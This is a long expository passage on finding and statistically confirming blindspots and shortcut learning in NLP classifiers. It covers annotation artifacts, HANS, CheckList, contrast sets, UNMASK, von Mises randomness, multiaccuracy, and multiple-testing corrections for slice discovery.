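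Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should have done no better than guessing, but it labeled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, it labeled about 53% correctly, compared with 35% for the most common label.

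The workers' writing habits had revealed the labels. They often contradicted a premise by adding a word such as "nobody" or "never". They added a purpose or a detail to neutral hypotheses, which made the sentences longer. They replaced specific words with general ones for entailment, such as "animals" and "outdoors", both of which appear in the example in SNLI's instructions. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts.

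An artifact is a property of the data, and a particular model may or may not use it. To test whether models use artifacts, "Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" divided the test pairs into those the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). DIIN, a strong model at the time, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. We would expect this gap if DIIN relied on artifacts, but the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons, and the split can't separate the two explanations.

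Newer datasets have artifacts too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on pairs written by language models. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, a rule based only on how many words the two sentences share had an F1 score of 57% before the researchers filtered the data. It scored 40% on the hard part of the filtered dataset, not far above the roughly 33% expected from random guessing among three equally common labels.

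### HANS, a test for three shortcuts

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, turned the general worry about artifacts into three specific hypotheses. They suspected that models trained on MNLI follow one or more of these heuristics:

- **Lexical overlap.** A premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to entail "The doctor paid the actor".
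- **Subsequence.** A premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent.** A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap.

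All three work well on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. A model that always followed the heuristic would be right on 89% of these pairs, which is higher than BERT's 84% on MNLI as a whole. High-overlap pairs could therefore look like a strength when measured by average accuracy. The contradicting pairs make up only 0.07% of the training data, so a test set of 10,000 pairs with the same mix would contain about seven of them.

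The HANS test set supplies many more. For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just for being implausible. Where an example depended on how a verb can be used, they chose verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%.

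They tested BERT and three earlier networks. The three figures in each of the last two columns are for lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent pairs:

| Model | Accuracy on MNLI | HANS pairs where the heuristic is right | HANS pairs where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA, which ignores word order | 72% | 99%, 100%, 97% | 1%, 2%, 3% |
| ESIM, which reads words in sequence | 77% | 98%, 100%, 99% | 1%, 2%, 1% |
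| SPINN, which uses grammatical structure | 67% | 96%, 96%, 93% | 2%, 6%, 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95%, 99%, 98% | 16%, 4%, 16% |

BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, though its 55% average across the six groups could also have come from guessing. Crowdworkers also found HANS difficult, but they were about equally accurate on the entailment pairs (75%) and the others (77%).

The heuristics don't describe BERT's behaviour perfectly. The overlap heuristic wrongly predicts that "The judge called the lawyer" entails "The lawyer called the judge", and that "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" entails "The actor saw the doctor". BERT got every pair of the first kind wrong, but was right on 39% of the second kind.

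McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the training data was responsible by adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, an increase of about 8%, and retraining the models. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy barely changed.

The repair was less successful when the added pairs left out some kinds of example. In one version, BERT's accuracy on valid passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" paired with "The tourists supported the authors", fell from 100% before the retraining to 0% after it. The added pairs still included many passives where the answer was non-entailment, so BERT had probably replaced one shortcut with another by learning to give that answer to passives in general.

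### CheckList and contrast sets

HANS tests one suspicion about one task. CheckList, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues propose, is a way of generating suspicions for any task. The tester goes through a list of capabilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and tries to write up to three types of test for each. These examples include the failure rates of Google's commercial sentiment service in late 2019:

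- **Minimum functionality test.** The tester writes simple inputs with known answers, usually from a template. One template combined a negation, a positive verb and a noun, as in "I didn't love the food". The service failed on 76% of them.
- **Invariance test.** The tester changes something that shouldn't matter. Replacing one place name with another in tweets to airlines, such as "Cuba" with "Canada", changed the service's answer 21% of the time.
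- **Directional expectation test.** The tester makes a change that should push the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding a negative phrase such as "You are lame" made the service's score noticeably more positive for 35% of tweets.

Invariance and directional tests compare the model's answers before and after a change to the input, so they need no labels and can run on any real text. The lack of labels also means that a model can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer both times.

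Tests can also be unfair. BERT's training data had only positive and negative labels, but it was supposed to classify sentences such as "The company is Australian" as neutral. It failed on 95% of them. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. These failures probably reflect the mismatch between the test and the training more than a problem with BERT's vocabulary.

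*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) starts from real test examples instead of templates. An expert edits an example slightly, usually so that its correct label changes. One IMDb review says that a film fails to connect with its audience, and the edited version says that it creates a deep connection. Both begin "Hardly one to be faulted for his ambition", so a model that relied mainly on the word "hardly" would tend to treat them alike.

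Formally, a contrast set C(x) is a sample of labelled inputs close to an original input x:

$$C(x)\subseteq\{(x',y')\mid d(x,x')<\varepsilon\}$$

Here d measures how different two inputs are, and ε is the largest difference allowed. In practice, the expert judges whether the inputs are close enough, without computing d or setting ε. A model is consistent on the set if it gets every member right. Consistency is much stricter than accuracy. A model that is right on 90% of inputs, with independent errors, would be consistent on only about 66% of sets of four.

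Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. They point out that failing a contrast set is more informative than passing one, because nobody can write every possible edit.

All these scores are too old to describe the models of 2026. Evidence on larger models is more limited. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested large language models on several kinds of shortcut, mainly in natural language inference, and found that a few worked examples in the prompt were not enough to stop them using shortcuts. The 2026 negation experiment by Yoon and colleagues was in effect a directional test, and recent models often failed it, but we can't infer from this how they would score on HANS.

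### UNMASK searches for the causes

Each of these tests depends on someone suspecting the right cause. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, described a program that proposes the causes itself and then checks whether a classifier depends on them. For MNLI, it works as follows:

1. **Proposing rules.** GPT-4o reads small batches of training pairs without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each with a line of code that says whether a pair has the pattern. These are slicing functions. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description. From 5,000 pairs, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after the program had removed faulty and duplicate ones.
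2. **Screening the data.** The program tests whether each pattern goes with a particular label, adjusts for the number of tests, and repeats the test on 30% of the pairs that it had set aside. It requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. It keeps the ten patterns with the best combination of strength, coverage and precision.
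3. **Screening the model.** The program looks at pairs that have the pattern but a different correct label. If the classifier predicts the associated label more often there than it does without the pattern, the pattern goes forward. All ten did, for both BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model from 2019.
4. **Editing the pairs.** GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended answer.

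For each accepted edit, the program compares the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label y<sub>k</sub> for the original x and its edited twin x̃:

$$\Delta p=p(y_k\mid\tilde x)-p(y_k\mid x)$$

The pattern counts as a cause if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues use the reverse check in DISCO, keeping a phrase and replacing the text around it.

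UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Five of the ten are shown here:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average Δp for BERT, in points | Edited pairs | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
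| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava interpret the last row as showing that a model may ignore even a very strong pattern in its training data. The row is weak evidence for this. Removing the pattern changed BERT's probability about as much as removing negation words did, but the test used only 27 pairs and, by their calculation, had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The evidence is better for RoBERTa, because three patterns that affected BERT changed RoBERTa's probabilities by less than 3 points.

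The positive results depend on the quality of the edits. A human reviewer judged that 45 of 50 edited MNLI pairs clearly kept their label and that the other five were borderline, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If a classifier rightly lowered its probability by 80 points on one edit in ten, those edits alone would change the average by −8. Such subtle shifts in meaning would rarely justify so large a drop, but they still make the smaller effects in the table less certain than their p-values suggest. GPT-4o also removed overlapping patterns together, so each figure is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

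In one printed example, an edit satisfies the code without removing the negation that the pattern describes. In the original hypothesis, neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, because "no one knows this construction style". The edited version uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead. The code counts the negation as removed only because its word list includes "can't" but not "cannot".

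### When using a cue is a mistake

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on two sentiment datasets. It found many words associated with one label, such as "superb" and "stupid", but removing them while preserving the sentiment changed BERT's probabilities by less than a point on average. None of the 13 patterns tested counted as a cause. They consider this result correct because sentiment words are part of what the task measures.

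The same reasoning raises a problem for their results on toxic comments. The largest effect, a fall of 67 points, came from removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid", a pattern they list as spurious. But insults are as much a part of toxicity as praise is of positive sentiment. An edit can show that a classifier uses a cue, but someone still has to decide whether it should use that cue for the task.

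Their other toxicity patterns are easier to call shortcuts. Six of the ten contained words for identities such as "black", "Muslim" or LGBTQ, and a comment isn't toxic just because it mentions a group of people.

### Removing the shortcut

After UNMASK confirms a set of patterns, it runs the code for each pattern over the training data and sorts the examples by label and by whether the pattern is present. Developers can then retrain the classifier on a more balanced mixture, where the patterns are less predictive of the label.

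On MNLI, the best method trained BERT alongside a small model that saw only the patterns, and gave extra weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT's accuracy rose from about 10% to 55% on the pairs where lexical overlap is misleading, although this varied widely across three training runs. Its accuracy reached only 19% on the pairs where the subsequence heuristic is misleading.

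Ravuru and Srivastava measured accuracy separately on toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight identities, then reported the lowest of the 16 figures. Retraining only BERT's final layer on balanced groups raised this lowest accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, but lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study had raised the lowest accuracy to 70.1% using hand-labelled groups.

An ordinary test set can hide the effect of such a repair. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that removing a related method from its model lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points. A small drop is expected because SNLI's test pairs contain the same artifacts as its training pairs.

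### Comparing an input with its twin

A developer who starts from causes compares the model's behaviour with the correct behaviour on a test, or with its behaviour on an edited copy of the same input. Under the other views, the developer compares the model's accuracy on a slice with its accuracy elsewhere.

The invented film reviews show why this matters. The classifier misclassifies 120 of the 600 reviews in slice A, which contain negated praise. Suppose someone rewrites each review to say the same thing without negation, so that "hardly a triumph" becomes "a failure". The effect of negation on the error rate is then

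$$\Delta_{\text{err}}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\Big(\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]-\mathbf{1}[f(\tilde x)\neq y]\Big)$$

If the classifier misclassifies 50 of the rewritten reviews, negation accounts for a net 70 errors, or 11.7 points. If it misclassifies 118, negation accounts for a net 2 errors, and the developer should look for another cause, perhaps the length of the reviews. The performance gap on slice A is 12 points in both cases.

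A shortcut can also raise accuracy on one slice and lower it on another. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a question-answering version of BERT contexts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly chose the man 89% of the time. When they swapped the roles so that the man was the doctor, it failed only 3% of the time. BERT was mostly choosing the man, which someone who saw only the average failure rate of 46% could mistake for confusion about the sentences. The blindspot is the slice where the woman is the doctor, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer there.

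UNMASK's final test doesn't quite establish a blindspot in this sense, because it measures probabilities and not errors. If the probability of "entailment" falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the answer stays the same. The strongest pattern in the table is having more than two shared words. About 61% of the pairs with this pattern are not entailments, and BERT could not reach 85% on MNLI if it got most of those wrong. The shared words influence BERT, but it usually still gives the correct answer.

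### Whether built inputs matter in use

One objection is that people may seldom write sentences like those in the tests. HANS includes "The judge by the actor stopped the banker", which is grammatical but odd. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a BERT model trained on film reviews with sentences about airlines, so the change of subject may explain some of its failures. BERT's 91.5% accuracy on real sentences with negation suggests that it handled most ordinary cases.

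The objection is right that a model's failure rate on inputs constructed for a test is not its error rate in use. A thousand sentences from one HANS template all test the same construction. If a model fails on 75% of inputs with some construction, and one review in a thousand contains it, the construction causes fewer than eight errors in 10,000 reviews.

But a construction that is rare in a test set may be common elsewhere. The rate of about seven contradicting pairs per 10,000 in MNLI reflects what crowdworkers chose to write, and a classifier's users may write differently. Invariance tests and contrast sets also avoid much of the problem by editing text that people wrote, though the edits can still produce unnatural sentences.

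Some evidence also comes from a product in use. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's commercial sentiment service. The team already had its own tests for negation and years of customer reports. It thought of roughly 30 tests, had time to run about 20, and found many bugs it hadn't known about, which it planned to fix. Nobody measured how often customers had run into these bugs.

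## When a subset of errors is more than chance

A blindspot proposed under any of the four views could be a coincidence. Even if a model's errors had no pattern, they would be more common in some groups of reviews than in others, just as ten tosses of a fair coin usually don't give exactly five heads. To tell a weakness from a coincidence, we first need to define what it means for errors to have no pattern.

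### Randomness relative to a set of rules

In 1919 the mathematician Richard von Mises proposed a definition of randomness based on gambling. Nobody can beat a fair coin by betting only on every third toss, or only after a run of tails. He called a sequence of tosses random if the share of heads settles to a fixed value in the long run, and settles to the same value in every part of the sequence that a gambler could select by an admissible rule. The main restriction, as *Randomness* (2015) explains, is that a rule can't use the result of the toss it selects, which excludes rules such as "bet on the tosses that come up heads".

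This carries over to a classifier's errors. Imagine an endless supply of film reviews. Let e(i) be 1 if the model misclassifies review i and 0 otherwise, and let s(i) be 1 if a slicing function s selects that review and 0 otherwise. The errors are random with respect to a set of slicing functions if every s in the set satisfies

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\sum_{i\le n}e(i)\,s(i)}{\sum_{i\le n}s(i)}=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\le n}e(i)$$

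A blindspot is a slice of inputs on which the model's error rate is higher than its overall error rate. The rule that defines the slice must also be one that someone could have chosen without looking at the errors.

One common requirement of fairness is that a model should make positive predictions equally often in every sensitive group. In *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning*, Derr and Williamson (2025) show that predictions meet this requirement exactly when they are random, in von Mises's sense, with respect to the rules that pick out those groups, because the two conditions are the same equation. They don't apply this result to errors, but doing so only requires recording the model's errors instead of its predictions. Von Mises let a rule use earlier results to decide whether to select the next one. Derr and Williamson simplify this by fixing the rules from the start, which suits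 blindspots better because whether a review contains negated praise doesn't depend on how the model did on other reviews.

A rule may use the correct label ("positive reviews in French") or the model's answer ("reviews the model called negative"), but not both, because together they determine whether the model was wrong, and a rule can't depend on that. When Wu and colleagues analyzed BiDAF, their first query about distractors broke this condition by requiring a wrong answer.

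### Why someone has to choose the rules

Von Mises never settled which rules are admissible, as *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) notes, and we can't admit all of them. If any list of tosses counts as a rule, then one rule selects exactly the tosses that came up heads, even if nobody could have written that list down beforehand. Only trivial sequences, such as endless heads, are random with respect to every such rule. Similarly, one list contains exactly the reviews that a model misclassifies, so admitting every list brings back the set of all errors.

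According to *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), Abraham Wald and others showed that the definition is sound only if the set of rules is fixed and countable, meaning its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Alonzo Church proposed using the computable rules, those that a program could apply. But some sequences pass every computable rule even though the running share of heads never falls below a half, which would not happen with a fair coin. This counterexample depends on the order of the results, so it matters less for a collection of reviews, where the order is usually arbitrary.

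Church's restriction has a bigger problem when the data are finite. A program can contain the text of the 800 misclassified reviews, so a computable rule can pick out the errors in any test set. Derr and Williamson conclude that no set of rules is right for every purpose, and that people must choose one for the problem at hand before they see the data. Otherwise, someone who already has the results can choose rules that make a model look weak or rules that make its errors look random.

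A set of rules can also be too small, because some gaps appear only when attributes are combined, as in DivExplorer's artificial dataset. Kearns and colleagues describe a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. In a population split evenly by race and sex, it accepts half of each race and half of each sex.

### How many rules the data can support

With a finite test set, luck affects the error rate on every slice, and how much luck we need to allow for depends on how many rules we consider. Suppose that a rule selects m held-out reviews. Let p be its true error rate, the one it would have on the endless supply, and let p̂ be the rate we measure. If someone fixed the rule in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

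$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

Now suppose there are C rules, each selecting m reviews. The probability that at least one measurement is off by ε or more is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, which is 2Ce<sup>−2mε²</sup>. If we want this to be no more than δ, we set the two equal and solve for ε:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2C/\delta)}{2m}}$$

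So with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the C measured error rates is within ε of the truth. If the slices differ in size, each has its own ε, and the argument still works. These are the margins for the two invented slices at δ = 0.05, where both have an error rate 12 points above the overall 8%:

| Rules considered | C | Margin for slice A (600 reviews) | Margin for slice B (25 reviews) |
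|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, fixed in advance | 1 | 5.5 points | 27 points |
| Any one word from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 points | 51 points |
| Any two words | about 50 million | 13 points | 65 points |
| Any subset of the 10,000 reviews | 2<sup>10,000</sup> | 240 points | 1,178 points |

If negated praise (slice A) was one of 10,000 rules, its true error rate is at least 9.6%. The overall error rate of 8% is also an estimate, but with 10,000 reviews the formula for a single rule puts it within 1.4 points of the true rate. The true overall rate is therefore at most 9.4%, still just below slice A's. For slice B, the true rate could be anything from zero to 71%. In the last row, the margins exceed 100 points, the most that two error rates can differ by. The statistical reason to limit the class of rules is that if every subset counts, the data can't rule out chance for any of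 them.

The margin grows slowly because C appears only inside a logarithm. Going from single words to pairs multiplies the number of rules by 5,000 but adds only three points to slice A's margin. Kearns and colleagues similarly observe that d attributes define 2<sup>d</sup> groups, but the number of examples needed to estimate all their rates to a given precision grows only in proportion to d.

When a class has infinitely many rules, its VC dimension roughly takes the place of ln C. The Spotlight's windows form such a class because they can have any centre and any width. In an embedding with 768 dimensions, spherical windows have a VC dimension of 769, which means they can divide some sets of 769 reviews in every possible way. With only 10,000 reviews, a region with a high error rate is therefore weak evidence of a systematic failure until someone checks it on new reviews.

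The formula is also very cautious because it has to hold for any error rate, including 50%, where chance has the most effect. Errors are rare here, and taking that into account gives a much stronger result for slice A. If negated praise were no harder than other reviews, the probability of 120 or more errors among 600 would be about 1.5 × 10<sup>−20</sup>. Multiplying that by the number of word pairs, 50 million, still gives less than one in a trillion.

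### Building the rules into a requirement

Instead of testing rules one by one, a developer can require that no rule in a chosen class be able to detect a bias in the model's predictions. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, define this as follows. Let f(x) be the model's predicted probability that review x is positive, and let y(x) be 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. The class 𝒞 contains functions c that give each review a number between −1 and 1. The model is (𝒞, α)-multiaccurate if every c in 𝒞 satisfies

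$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,(f(x)-y(x))\big]\le\alpha$$

A slicing function is a c that equals 1 inside the slice and 0 outside it. If the class also contains −c, the condition limits bias in both directions.

Suppose the classifier outputs only 0 or 1, and all 120 errors in slice A are negative reviews that it called positive. The average is then 120/10,000, or 0.012, so the model fails the condition at α = 0.01. Slice B's errors can contribute at most 5/10,000, or 0.0005. If half of slice A's errors were instead positive reviews called negative, the two kinds would cancel out and the average would be zero, although the error rate would still be 20%.

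Multiaccuracy therefore limits bias, and it limits the error rate only when the class is rich enough. Kim and colleagues prove that if a slice S makes up at least a share γ of the inputs, a multiaccurate model has

$$\mathrm{err}(S)\le\frac{2(\alpha+\tau)}{\gamma}$$

Here τ measures how far some c in the class is from matching the correct labels on the slice. A perfect match would be 1 on the slice's negative reviews, −1 on its positive ones and 0 everywhere else, and τ is the average difference from this over all inputs. For slice A, γ is 0.06. If α is 0.001 and some c differs from a perfect match only by having the wrong sign on ten of the 600 reviews, τ is 0.002 and the error rate can't exceed 10%. For slice B, the same α and τ give a limit of 240%, which doesn't restrict the error rate.

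Ideally the class would contain every possible function, but a model could then meet the standard only by reproducing the correct labels exactly, which no method can learn to do from a small sample. Kim and colleagues therefore define a practical audit that uses a learning program, such as a decision tree. The program is trained on a sample of labelled data to predict f(x) − y(x), the model's error on each input. If its predictions are also accurate on new data, the errors have a pattern. A program that is too flexible will fit noise in the sample, and one that is too simple will miss real patterns, so the result of an audit depends partly on the program.

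### What Kearns and colleagues proved about searching

Even when there are enough data to support a large class of rules, a search through it may take too long. Kearns and colleagues proved this for two measures, the share of people that a classifier accepts and its false positive rate. On either measure, they multiply a group's share of the population by its gap from the overall rate, and the group violates the requirement if the product exceeds a threshold γ. (For false positives, only the group members whose correct label is negative count towards its share.)

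They showed that finding such a group is essentially equivalent to weak agnostic learning, in which an algorithm must find a rule that predicts yes/no labels somewhat better than guessing whenever some rule in the class beats guessing by a large enough margin. Here, the labels are the classifier's own decisions. Each problem reduces to the other with some loss in the constants, and they state the result for classifiers that accept half of the people.

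Earlier work had shown that weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, even for simple classes. So, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, for some distributions of data no algorithm can solve the auditing problem in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). This holds for conjunctions of yes/no attributes, the kind of rule that Slice Finder searches, and for rules that compare a weighted sum of attributes with a cutoff.

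The theorem concerns the worst case, so auditing may still be feasible in practice. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to audit a real dataset with 18 protected attributes. The theorem doesn't cover overall error rates. The argument would probably extend to them, because the proof lets a classifier's decisions be any pattern of yes and no, and its errors are also such a pattern, but Kearns and colleagues don't prove this. The main lesson for someone looking for blindspots is that a fast search may find nothing even though the class contains a bad slice.

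### Testing many slices at once

Slice B, the reviews with "gossamer", has a p-value of about 0.045, meaning luck alone would produce a result at least that extreme about 4.5% of the time. Researchers often call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and slice B meets that threshold. This would be modest evidence of a blindspot if someone had suspected the word in advance. But a search through 1,000 random slices of 25 reviews would turn up about 45 results this extreme by luck.

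The probability that m independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95<sup>m</sup>. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives this as more than 64% for 20 tests and more than 99% for 100.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, each slice needs a p-value of 0.00005 or less, which for a slice of 25 reviews means at least ten errors. The correction keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it also reduces the power of the search, the probability of detecting a real weakness.

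A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate. If a search reports R slices and V of them are false, this is

$$\mathrm{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the C p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is no more than k/C times the chosen rate. It then reports the first k slices. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses it to flag groups of people for whom a model underperforms. For Slice Finder, Chung and colleagues preferred a method that uses the fact that slices tested early are more likely to be problematic.

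An invented search shows the trade-off. Suppose it tests 1,000 slices of 25 reviews, of which 50 have a true error rate of 20% and the other 950 have the ordinary 8%. On average, it would report:

| Method | Errors needed | False slices reported | Real slices reported (of 50) | Share of reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% level | 5 | 43 | 29 | 60% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% rate | about 8 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 8% |
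| Bonferroni, 5% level | 10 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 1% |

The search reports mostly false positives without a correction and misses most of the real weaknesses with one. No choice of correction solves this, because 25 reviews per slice contain too little information. With 100 reviews per slice, even Bonferroni would find about 22 of the 50 real weaknesses.

Whether it is worse to flag a group wrongly or to certify it wrongly depends on what people will do with the result. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) distinguishes between flagging a group on which a model may do badly and certifying that the model does well enough on a group. Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate more serious, so they limit the chance of issuing even one. For flags, they control only the false discovery rate. With this rate set at 10%, they searched the COMPAS data on defendants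 for groups with false positive rates more than five points above average, and flagged nearly every group aged under 25.

Tests of overlapping slices, such as long reviews and reviews with negated praise, aren't independent, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure doesn't limit the expected share of false flags under every kind of dependence. Cherian and Candès prove that it does in large samples, however much the slices overlap, when each answer is either right or wrong and the baseline rate is known in advance. They expect the result to hold also when the baseline is estimated, and in their simulations the share of false flags was well below the limit.

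### What happens when a search ranks slices by their gap

Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) show in *SubROC* how badly an uncorrected search can do on real data. They took tables of data about people, such as census records, and split each into four parts for training, searching, testing significance and final evaluation. They measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

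To test a slice, they drew 1,000 random subsets of the validation data with the same size and balance of labels. The p-value is the share of those subsets on which the model did at least as badly as on the slice. For slice A, each random subset would contain 600 film reviews, with about 48 errors and almost never more than 70. Matching the balance of labels keeps a slice from looking weak just because it contains more positive examples than usual.

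They first ranked slices by their gap in ROC AUC alone, with a minimum size of 20. In the main results, the top five slices on each of five datasets had an average of 22 to 29 members, and only one of the 25 passed the significance test. On a dataset about adults' incomes, the top five had an average gap of 0.92, close to the maximum, but none passed. A search that favoured larger slices with more balanced labels found an average gap of only 0.06 on the same dataset, but 77 of its top 100 slices passed.

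Their test has a small flaw. If the model does worse on the slice than on any of the 1,000 random subsets, the p-value is zero, which stays significant after any correction for multiple tests. About one slice in 1,000 would get this result by chance. A search that tested 100 slices with no real weakness could therefore report at least one of them in up to about 10% of runs instead of the intended 5%.

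*Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a more recent audit of language models, fixes the candidate properties first, compares their apparent effects with those of decoys, which are stand-in properties with no real link to the errors, and then checks the remaining candidates on held-out data. The procedure recovered strong associations that the researchers had set up themselves but reported none on two public benchmarks, where a standard test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction also found none. The paper notes that audits of this size rarely confirm a moderate effect on a single property, so the models may have had weaknesses that the audit couldn't detect.

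Significance tests also don't remove the repetition that PREMISE was designed to avoid. Hedderich and colleagues observe that methods for finding statistically significant patterns often return hundreds of thousands of them, even from small datasets.

### Why a slice looks worse in the data that suggested it

A search that picks slices for their high error rates tends to overestimate those rates. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on designing experiments, explains that the largest observed effects are usually large partly because of luck, which doesn't carry over to new data.

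In the search through 1,000 slices, some slices with a true error rate of 8% will have five or more errors by chance. Their measured error rate averages 21%, but it would fall back to 8% on new reviews. The worst of them would probably have seven or eight errors, an error rate of around 30%, even though nothing is wrong with the model there.

Chance can also make a real weakness look worse than it is. Suppose a slice of 25 reviews has a true error rate of 12%. It will have five or more errors about 17% of the time, and in those cases its measured error rate will average 22%. A developer who reports the slice would be right that the model is weak there, but would put the gap at 14 points when it is really four. Chance has much less effect on a slice as large as A, whose error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 8 points for slice B.

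Some methods correct an estimate without new data, such as shrinkage, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average, and confidence intervals that take the selection into account. Both require a model of how the selection happened, which is hard to specify when a person noticed the slice while reading errors. Held-out data avoid this problem because the luck that got the slice selected doesn't affect them.

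Splitting the data leaves fewer examples in each part. If a developer splits the 10,000 film reviews in half, each half has about 300 reviews with negated praise, which is plenty, but only 12 or 13 with "gossamer". Cherian and Candès recommend such a split when there are infinitely many possible groups. A regression tree produces a short list of candidate groups from one half, and the other half is used only to test that list.

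### Settling a disputed case

The 25 reviews that suggested slice B can't show whether it is real. To find out, a developer would write down the rule, collect new reviews that match it regardless of the model's answers, and compare their error rate with 8%. Since the rule is a single word, a program can search unlabelled reviews for it, and people need to label only the matches. "Gossamer" appears in one review in 400, so finding 100 new matches would mean searching about 40,000 reviews.

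With 100 new reviews and a single test at the 5% level, the developer would need at least 14 errors to confirm the weakness. The probability of seeing that many is 95% if the true error rate is 20%, and 3% if it is 8%. With only 25 new reviews, the developer would need at least five errors, and the probability of confirming a true rate of 20% would drop to 58%.

A failure to confirm a blindspot is weaker evidence against it when the sample is small. Two errors in 25 reviews is 8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 26%, so the slice could still be as bad as it first looked. Nine errors in 100 gives an interval of about 4% to 16%, which excludes a true rate of 20% but not one of 12%.

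If the developer changes the rule, say to "negative reviews that contain 'gossamer'", they need new reviews to test it, because they chose the change using the old ones. Kim and colleagues' method for repairing a classifier takes a fresh sample in every round for the same reason.

Slice A's p-value is so low that the number of rules someone might have considered can't explain its errors, but the way its members were chosen could still have inflated its error rate. The person who noticed the slice was reading the model's mistakes, and it isn't always clear which reviews count as "negated praise". Suppose 1,500 reviews could reasonably count, and the reader included all 120 misclassified ones but left out 900 borderline reviews that the model got right. The true error rate would then be 120/1,500, or exactly 8%. No correction for multiple tests can fix this, because the choice of members depended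 on the errors. To settle the question, two or more people who can't see the model's answers could sort a new batch of reviews. If they largely agree on which ones contain negated praise, and the error rate on those is still near 20%, then the slice is real.

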